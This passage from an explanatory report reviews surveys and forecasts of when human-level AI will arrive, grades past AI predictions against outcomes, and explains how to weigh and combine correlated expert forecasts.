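AI Impacts asks when HLMI will be feasible but not how. Two other polls asked whether current methods could lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% of them thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

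The drop from 76% to 52% between the two polls, about 18 months apart, doesn't establish that doubt about current methods fell, because the questions and the groups surveyed were different. A researcher who gives scaling a 30% chance of success would have called it "unlikely" in the AAAI survey, and could have told Cybernews that current methods "might" be enough without changing their mind. "Scaling up" may also be narrower than "current methods", since many people would count new training techniques and agent software as part of today's methods but not as scaling. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 people at random, the margin of error on 52% would be about ten points in either direction.

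Four of the Cybernews respondents (3.9%) said AGI cannot be built. The poll is too small to measure such a rare opinion precisely, but its result is consistent with the general impression that few AI researchers think human-level AI is impossible in principle.

The poll is more useful for showing how people combine views on methods and dates. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. On that definition, 22.3% said AGI exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 52% also said that AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18% must have given both answers. Unless they contradicted themselves, these researchers expect someone to make the breakthrough within five years. The same people would therefore be counted both as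 sceptics about current methods and as believers in short timelines, depending on which question was tabulated.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions) and the general public. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and used the Institute's definition of AGI, a system better than top professionals at non-physical work.

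The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked for the date if this happens. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047.

The experts' date of 2050 for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Multiplying their probabilities by 0.8 to account for this gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers. The date also depends on when a majority of the panel agrees that a system qualifies, so it includes any years experts spend arguing about that.

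LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether they change their minds. In mid-2025 and again in 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer. These shifts are small compared with the jump in the HLMI date after ChatGPT.

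In 2026 the experts gave, on average, a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040. They put the chance of AGI by about the same date at only around 20%. Most of them seem to think AI could transform society without meeting the Institute's definition of AGI, so a late AGI forecast is poor evidence that someone expects AI to have little effect.

The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks, which was 1.5 hours when the wave began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Getting from 3.4 to eight hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the two answers imply that each doubling after 2026 will take two and a half to three years.

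Experts may believe that progress will slow this sharply, perhaps because spending on compute can't keep growing. They may also have extended a trend to answer the short-range question and answered the long-range one with general caution. Superforecasters predicted 2028 for the eight-hour mark, and the public predicted 2037. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for very early dates, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. At that pace, the 3.1 hours that METR reported in May for Claude Mythos Preview would have grown to eight hours before the end of 2026. These forecasts all use the same threshold, so different definitions of "AGI" can't explain the gap between 2026 and 2037.

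Even a careful panel's forecasts can lose precision when they are summarised. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-winning novels, outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this misreported the answers. The exact question matters a great deal for a scenario with so many parts, because a person might well give 23% to "this will be the closest of three descriptions" and 3% to "all of this will happen".

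### Platforms, models and company leaders

Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, has two long-running questions on general AI. The easier question, on "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game called Montezuma's Revenge. The harder question requires a longer Turing test, high scores on exams and programming problems, and the ability to assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026 the site's forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the harder version, with 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters on each.

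These definitions are more precise than "human level", but neither requires a machine that can do most people's jobs. The dates also depend on someone running the tests on one system. The forecasts have moved a lot. Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, so the most recent forecast for the harder question is slightly later than last year's.

Heads of laboratories usually give earlier dates and vaguer definitions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that human-level AI could arrive by 2028, according to Tom's Guide. "Could" might mean a 10% chance or an 80% chance. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, was more exact in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He gave a 50% chance that by 2028 a machine would be able to do the kinds of cognitive work people typically can.

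| Who, and when | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI: beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs, and most panelists agree | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so |
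| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if so |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI: four tests, all on a computer | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | 66% say it exists or will within five years |
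| AI Futures, April 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | Before the end of 2026, if its doubling time holds |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level AI | "Could" arrive by 2028 |
| Legg, 2023 | The cognitive work people typically do | 50% by 2028 |

Formal models give widely different dates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which the median dates were 2052 for Cotra's biological anchors, 2064 for brain emulation, after 2100 for Davidson's base rates and after 3000 for a model that counts the insights still missing. Forecasts by groups and individuals in the same review varied much less, from about 2039 to 2060. The models may disagree more because each rests on a single line of reasoning, while people hedge between several. People also know what others have predicted and may stay close to it.

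### How much of the disagreement is about wording?

Different definitions explain much of the gap between the dates in the table. Metaculus's two questions draw broadly similar crowds, and the one with harder tests has a date four years later. AI Impacts gives its two questions to random samples from the same group of researchers, and the dates are 56 years apart. The dates can be much closer when different groups forecast the same threshold. LEAP's experts and superforecasters differ by only three years on AGI.

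The averages don't show how widely individual researchers disagree. In the 2023 survey, some researchers estimated when HLMI would become 50% likely. Although they all answered the same question, the middle 70% of their answers ranged from 7 to 50 years, a gap of 43 years. Switching to the probability format moved the median answer by about 20 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 50. For HLMI, then, researchers answering the same question disagree by about as much as changing the question shifts the median. For FAOL the disagreement is far larger, with the middle 70% of answers ranging from 20 to 200 years.

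People often disagree even about narrow claims, so the vagueness of "every task" may not fully explain why their forecasts differ. When AI Impacts asked when the job of retail salesperson would be fully automated, the middle half of the probabilities for 2043 ran from 30% to 90%. A Millennium Prize Problem is about as well defined as any goal in science, yet experts also disagreed about when AI would solve one. In a 2025 LEAP survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

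A pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) may help explain such differences. The researchers asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. When the question added that AI systems already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%. They still thought such a speed-up unlikely, so they mostly doubted how far such systems would accelerate research, and were less doubtful that AI would reach that point.

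## How accurate have experts and forecasters been about AI?

When forecasts differ this much, one way to choose between them is to check who has been right before. Since the 1950s, people have predicted that human-level AI would exist by dates that have now passed, and they were wrong. But a forecast that is decades too late can't be shown to be wrong until human-level AI exists, so until then the record will contain only optimists' errors, even if most forecasters are too pessimistic. Forecasts of smaller things, such as next year's test scores, are a fairer test of skill because they can miss in either direction.

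### The first predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Another founder, Marvin Minsky, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

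Luke Muehlhauser (2016) read these predictions in context for Open Philanthropy and concluded that the early hype was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon went on to say that people would keep their advantage in some manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face service, so he may not have meant anything like HLMI. The most embarrassing quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quotes Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable in other ways, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

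Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Nearly three-quarters therefore did not make the overoptimistic forecast their generation is remembered for. By then most AI researchers were learning how hard the problem was, and Muehlhauser found few later experts who discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, which were programs for narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders.

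### Always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) placed it 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts had no visible advantage. They had expected this because experts tend to do well at tasks with quick feedback, which most people who predict human-level AI never get.

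The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala's published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

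Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by type of forecaster. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for people working specifically on AGI, 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. These groups are tiny, but they do seem to differ. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. This gap doesn't show which group knows more, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a date in public give one roughly a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys.

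The data don't support another popular theory, that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and AI Impacts found almost no correlation between people's ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be.

The preference for dates about twenty years away survives the correction, though weakly. Repeatedly predicting the same wait isn't always an error. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year should put the median date about twenty years ahead, and should do the same a decade later if that estimate hasn't changed. By Davidson's reasoning, the continued failure to build it should lower the estimate a little. The resemblance to failed predictions is also partly a selection effect, because only predictions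 with fairly short waits could have failed by 2012.

### Milestones on the way

Many of the forecasts for narrower milestones in AI Impacts' surveys can now be checked. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the forecasts from 2016 and 2022 with what had happened by 2023. The 2016 forecasters did well. Six milestones came earlier than their median date and six came later or were overdue, and the forecasters got the year exactly right for an AI that could write a high-school history essay. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, two errors cancelled out because language abilities arrived sooner than researchers expected, while game-playing and robotics took longer.

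The 2022 group did far worse, although they had six more years of evidence. Nine milestones came earlier than their median date and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did. Some had happened before the survey. For example, a program beat professional poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

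Alexander suspects that respondents were mostly reporting how hard a task sounded. A fairly hard task would sound five to ten years away whenever they were asked, so the forecast would be right if the survey happened to take place five to ten years before the task was achieved. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the predicted dates for the same milestones moved later by a median of three years. Without new information, the dates should not have moved, and if respondents had given the same number of years as before, the dates would have moved by six years. The 2016 forecasts may therefore have been accurate largely by luck.

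### Forecasting tournaments

Superforecasters, who forecast regularly for prizes or reputation, underestimated AI progress in a 2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor. They predicted scores on two benchmarks for June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best model had scored about 7% at the benchmark's launch. The superforecasters predicted about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. On MMLU they predicted 57%, and the result was 68%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than they did. He learned from this, and when he forecast both scores again for July 2023, the results fell near the middle of his ranges.

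The largest test of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and which ended a month before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They answered questions on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

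The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
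| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. These results favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters', by a likelihood ratio closer to that from a single result, somewhere between two and four, than to the ratio of about 65 from multiplying all four together. Multiplying assumes that the results are independent, but much the same improvement in language models produced all of them, so anyone who failed to foresee it was bound to miss several questions together.

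The experts on climate technology were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Perhaps experts are simply optimistic about their own fields, and AI happened to be a field where optimism was right. If so, the AI experts deserve less credit for their forecasts.

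Across all the tournament's questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. However, individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

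The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-range accuracy therefore didn't help the organisers decide whose long-range views to trust, as they had hoped it would. The long-range beliefs were about risk, not the date of human-level AI, and 38 questions may be too few to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Still, these results don't support dismissing either side of the long-range argument as bad forecasters.

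Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias, but this average hid errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of new research papers. Some of the questions had little to do with AI progress, since the ones on computing power partly concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The forecasts also scored only slightly better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers, and much worse than Metaculus forecasts usually do.

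Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated spending on AI. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. Given current spending, that is almost certainly far too low. Anyone who expected so little spending would naturally have expected slower progress.

### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

After these surprises, at least some forecasters caught up. Epoch AI graded 421 people's answers to a survey about 2025. Most of them were fairly junior readers of an AI newsletter. Half of the group expected HLMI by 2030, making the group far more bullish than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

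| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
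| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The starting points for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from OpenAI's o3, which some respondents didn't have when they answered.)

The median forecast was nearly exact on two of the benchmarks and too high on only one. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which surprised even this group, many of whom had expected it to double or triple. They overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

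People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on these questions as people who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this may be because people expect HLMI late for different reasons. Some think benchmark scores will rise slowly, while others expect scores to rise quickly but think they have little to do with HLMI. A year of quickly rising scores would be evidence against the first view but not the second.

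Someone who forecasts well one year can still be wrong later. Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters, but in 2026 she wrote a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

Todd reviewed a wider set of forecasts in October 2026 and thinks nearly everyone, including himself, had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. When he joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, he expected faster progress than most of its members. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch corrected many of the test problems between those two scores, so the 94% isn't strictly comparable, but the earlier score had already exceeded his forecast for 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best model had already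 scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July.

Todd thinks company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. If they say something will happen in six months, he suggests expecting it in six to eighteen. He adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

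The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was too fast on most of what it predicted for its first year. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario took roughly eighteen months. Counting every prediction separately gives a median of 84%, though the group considers that a worse measure. Among its errors, the scenario overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025, a figure set before METR's trial found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI.

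By October 2026, Todd put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, which made the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the group was grading its own work, and it's too early to judge the most important prediction, the leap to superintelligence. At 65% of the original pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

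### The mathematics forecast

Experts' biggest miss was on a task harder than a benchmark, solving a major open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to do this until about 2054. OpenAI announced a proof for one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, 21 months later. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%. The prize committee has yet to validate the proof, which could take years, but AI had already settled many other open problems by the time of the announcement.

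Researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted that AI would prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal by 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 predicted 2037. Both dates now look too late. Armstrong and Sotala had warned that the timing of progress is much harder to predict when it depends on new insights than when it depends on steady work. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date.

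This is good evidence that a long-range expert forecast can be decades too late, which the record of failed predictions about human-level AI could not have shown. But it is only one milestone, and people noticed it because the error was so large. Alexander's list also includes milestones that researchers expected too early. In 2016, for example, they expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could by 2023.

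### Predictions that came too early

In a well-known 2016 prediction, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this prediction as missed. It cites figures showing that the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, while a shortage persisted.

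Radiologist headcount is a good test of Hinton's advice but a poor test of his claim about performance, because hospitals might hire more radiologists even if software read scans better than people do. That could happen because doctors order more scans, because regulators and patients want a person to be responsible, or because reading scans is only part of the job. Hinton drew a conclusion about an occupation from a claim about one task. Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys seem to avoid that inference, since they give much later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks.

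Elon Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which the AI Forecast Ledger also marks as missed. "Smarter" is vague, but the forecast was wrong on any reasonable reading. At the end of 2025, the best model on METR's scale still failed about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours, and many people could do those tasks.

Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 is harder to score, although the ledger lists it as a miss too. AI could write 90% of the code at an AI company years before it did so for programmers in general. Writing 90% of the code would also not amount to doing 90% of the work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and whether he was right similarly depends on what counts as joining. Some companies used agents that year, but few would have considered them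 part of their staff.

Only one of the five forecasts that the ledger had settled by September 2026 was right. That doesn't mean AI forecasts come true 20% of the time, because the ledger deliberately collects the most prominent ones, and AI models help to check its verdicts. The correct forecast was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Google DeepMind's model did with 35 points out of 42. Counting this as a successful forecast is slightly generous, because a bet shows only that a person thinks the event more likely than the odds imply, and that person may still expect to lose.

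The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That record could be excellent or bad, depending on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It marks three major predictions as on track, four as undecided and one as wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fade.

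### From test scores to human-level AI

Most groups underestimated benchmark scores, often badly, so there is some reason to expect scores above the next panel's forecast, though it is harder to say how far above. But many of the misses share a cause, so counting each one separately overstates the evidence. Todd traces many of his own errors to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, which affected mathematics, programming and revenue at once. The dozens of missed questions since 2021 may reflect only two surprises: the jump in language models in 2022 and the faster pace after 2024.

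Forecasts of how people will use AI have erred in both directions. Predictions that AI would replace workers were premature, but forecasters underestimated AI revenue and the share of work tasks done with AI's help, which was 5.7% at the end of 2025 when most had expected about 4%. These results are consistent if customers will pay for a tool that helps with part of a job long before any tool can do the whole job. Because HLMI and FAOL require AI to do the whole job, the premature predictions about radiologists and agents are the closest thing to a test of forecasts about HLMI. However, those predictions are a handful of remarks by famous people, not the median of a survey.

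A forecast of HLMI combines a guess about how fast AI systems will improve with a guess about how much improvement HLMI requires. The scorecards test the first guess, so if researchers' forecasts for benchmarks were three years too late, that doesn't mean their forecasts for HLMI are also three years too late. Scores rose much faster than expected, but radiologists kept their jobs. Forecasters should probably expect faster improvement, which makes the HLMI date earlier, but also expect HLMI to require more improvement, which makes it later. The mathematical discoveries are real work of the kind that HLMI includes, so they should make the expected date somewhat earlier.

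Nobody has a track record on human-level AI itself, and older long-range forecasts are little help in judging how far to trust predictions about it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past forecasts of ten years or more on all kinds of subjects and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because so many were too vague to score.

One relevant result from the 2022 tournament is still to come, on whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

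## How much should a forecast move you when experts disagree?

An expert's forecast is evidence, and its strength is measured by its likelihood ratio, the chance that the expert would make the forecast if it is true divided by the chance if it is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of human-level AI within five years, and the head of an AI company says it will arrive by then. Such a person might have a 90% chance of saying this if it is true and a 70% chance if it is false, because optimism helps to raise money. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which should move the listener from 20% to 24%. If the speaker had instead argued for years that AI is far off, those chances might be 30% and 5%. The ratio would then be 6, which should move the listener from 20% to 60%.

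That second update is too large if the listener searched for a sceptic who had changed their mind. If there are a hundred prominent sceptics, about five would change their minds even if the claim were false, so there is almost certainly at least one to find. The share of sceptics who have changed their minds would be better evidence, but it is hard to estimate because journalists rarely write about the ones who haven't.

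### Agreement among people who read the same papers

Averaging many forecasts helps because people's separate errors partly cancel. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel. Suppose each of n forecasters makes errors with variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the group's average is

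σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of k independent forecasters has a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

This is the "design effect" that Leslie Kish described in 1965, according to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). If the correlation between forecasters, r, is 0.2, the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey are equivalent to about five independent ones. Doubling the number of researchers would raise that figure by less than 0.01, because it can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

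Suppose each researcher's date for HLMI typically misses by 20 years. The average of 1,580 dates would then typically miss by six months if the researchers' errors were independent, but by about nine years if the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.2. A survey's published margin of error reflects only the six-month figure.

Nobody has measured r for forecasts of human-level AI, because that would require knowing when it arrives, so 0.2 is only an illustration. The formula also assumes, as *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) does in its simplest model, that all forecasters are equally accurate and that the errors of every pair are equally correlated, but two colleagues probably share more errors than two strangers.

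*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament on world events, three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions. That is about twenty times as often as if their errors were independent, partly because some questions are hard for everyone. Team-mates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than forecasters on different teams, while people who shared only their training had no extra errors in common. Team membership may not have been random, but the result suggests that reading other people's answers reduces independence more than learning the same methods does.

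People who forecast AI often read each other's answers. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that probably few of those who quote a date have worked it out themselves, and that all the knowledge behind the dates may come from the same ten or so people. If thirty acquaintances say "about 2040", they may all be repeating Cotra's report. Chatbots are a newer source of shared error, because many forecasters can consult the same one privately, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns.

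One remedy is for people to give the forecast they would make without deferring to anyone. One participant in the discussion of *Broad Timelines* usually gives probabilities close to that forecast. After taking other people's views into account, the same person has a somewhat wider range of dates and a later median.

Asking different kinds of people also helps more than asking more of the same kind. If a second survey asked 1,580 economists, and their errors had a correlation of 0.2 with each other and 0.1 with the AI researchers' errors, the two surveys together would be worth between six and seven independent people. Surveying twice as many AI researchers would be worth five.

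Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. The agreement adds only a little, because the methods aren't very independent. The same few AI releases moved all of them, and Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys and models before they answer.

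Surveying more experts does not correct an error that most of them make. If everyone who trains neural networks overlooks the same missing ability, surveying a million of them will not reveal it.

### Combining three forecasts

Suppose three equally credible people give HLMI a 5%, 20% and 60% chance of arriving by a certain year.

| Rule | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the probabilities | 28% |
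| Median | 20% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 21% |
| Geometric mean of the odds, extremised with a power of 1.5 | 12% |

The third figure comes from converting the forecasts to odds (1/19, 1/4 and 3/2), multiplying them and taking the cube root. The result is odds of 0.27, or a probability of 21%.

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the three has the right theory of AI progress and we can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts from a similar case, in which someone has two expert opinions and doesn't know which to trust. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The mean never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains. In the example, the three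 people's scores would average 0.57 if HLMI arrives and 0.13 if it doesn't. Their mean forecast would score 0.51 or 0.08, which is still worse than the best of the three.

The case for the geometric mean of odds is that it treats new evidence consistently. Suppose all three agree that a new result triples the odds. The geometric mean gives 45% whether they update before or after combining their forecasts. The arithmetic mean gives 46% if they update first and 54% if they combine first.

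The geometric mean also responds much more to extreme forecasts. If the most doubtful person said 0.1% instead of 5%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 28% to 27%, while the geometric mean would fall from 21% to 7%. This is an advantage if that person knows something decisive, but a serious fault if they are merely overconfident. A single forecast of 0% makes the whole result zero, so Adamczewski couldn't apply the rule directly to AI Impacts' survey, where many of the fitted curves are practically 0% or 100% in almost any year. When he capped the extreme answers, he found that limiting every forecast to between 10% and 90% gave a geometric mean that roughly matches the arithmetic mean. The published curve therefore hardly distinguishes a researcher who thinks HLMI unlikely from one who thinks it nearly impossible.

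Extremising means moving a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than one. Suppose two detectives each start at 50% on a suspect's guilt, and each moves to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, after finding a clue. If the clues are independent, together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, so the average of 80% is too low. If both detectives found the same clue, 80% is right. In the model of *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), a combined forecast needs extremising more often than not when forecasters differ in how much they know. AI forecasters have mostly seen the same evidence, so the case for extremising their forecasts is weak.

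It isn't clear whether to move the forecast up or down. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) recommends moving it away from the prior, which need not be 50%. The paper proves that this has a better worst case than plain averaging, as long as each extra expert tends to add less information than the one before. If the prior in the HLMI example is 50%, a power of 1.5 moves the forecast from 21% down to 12%. If the prior is 10%, the experts' 21% is already above it, so the same power moves the forecast up to 30%.

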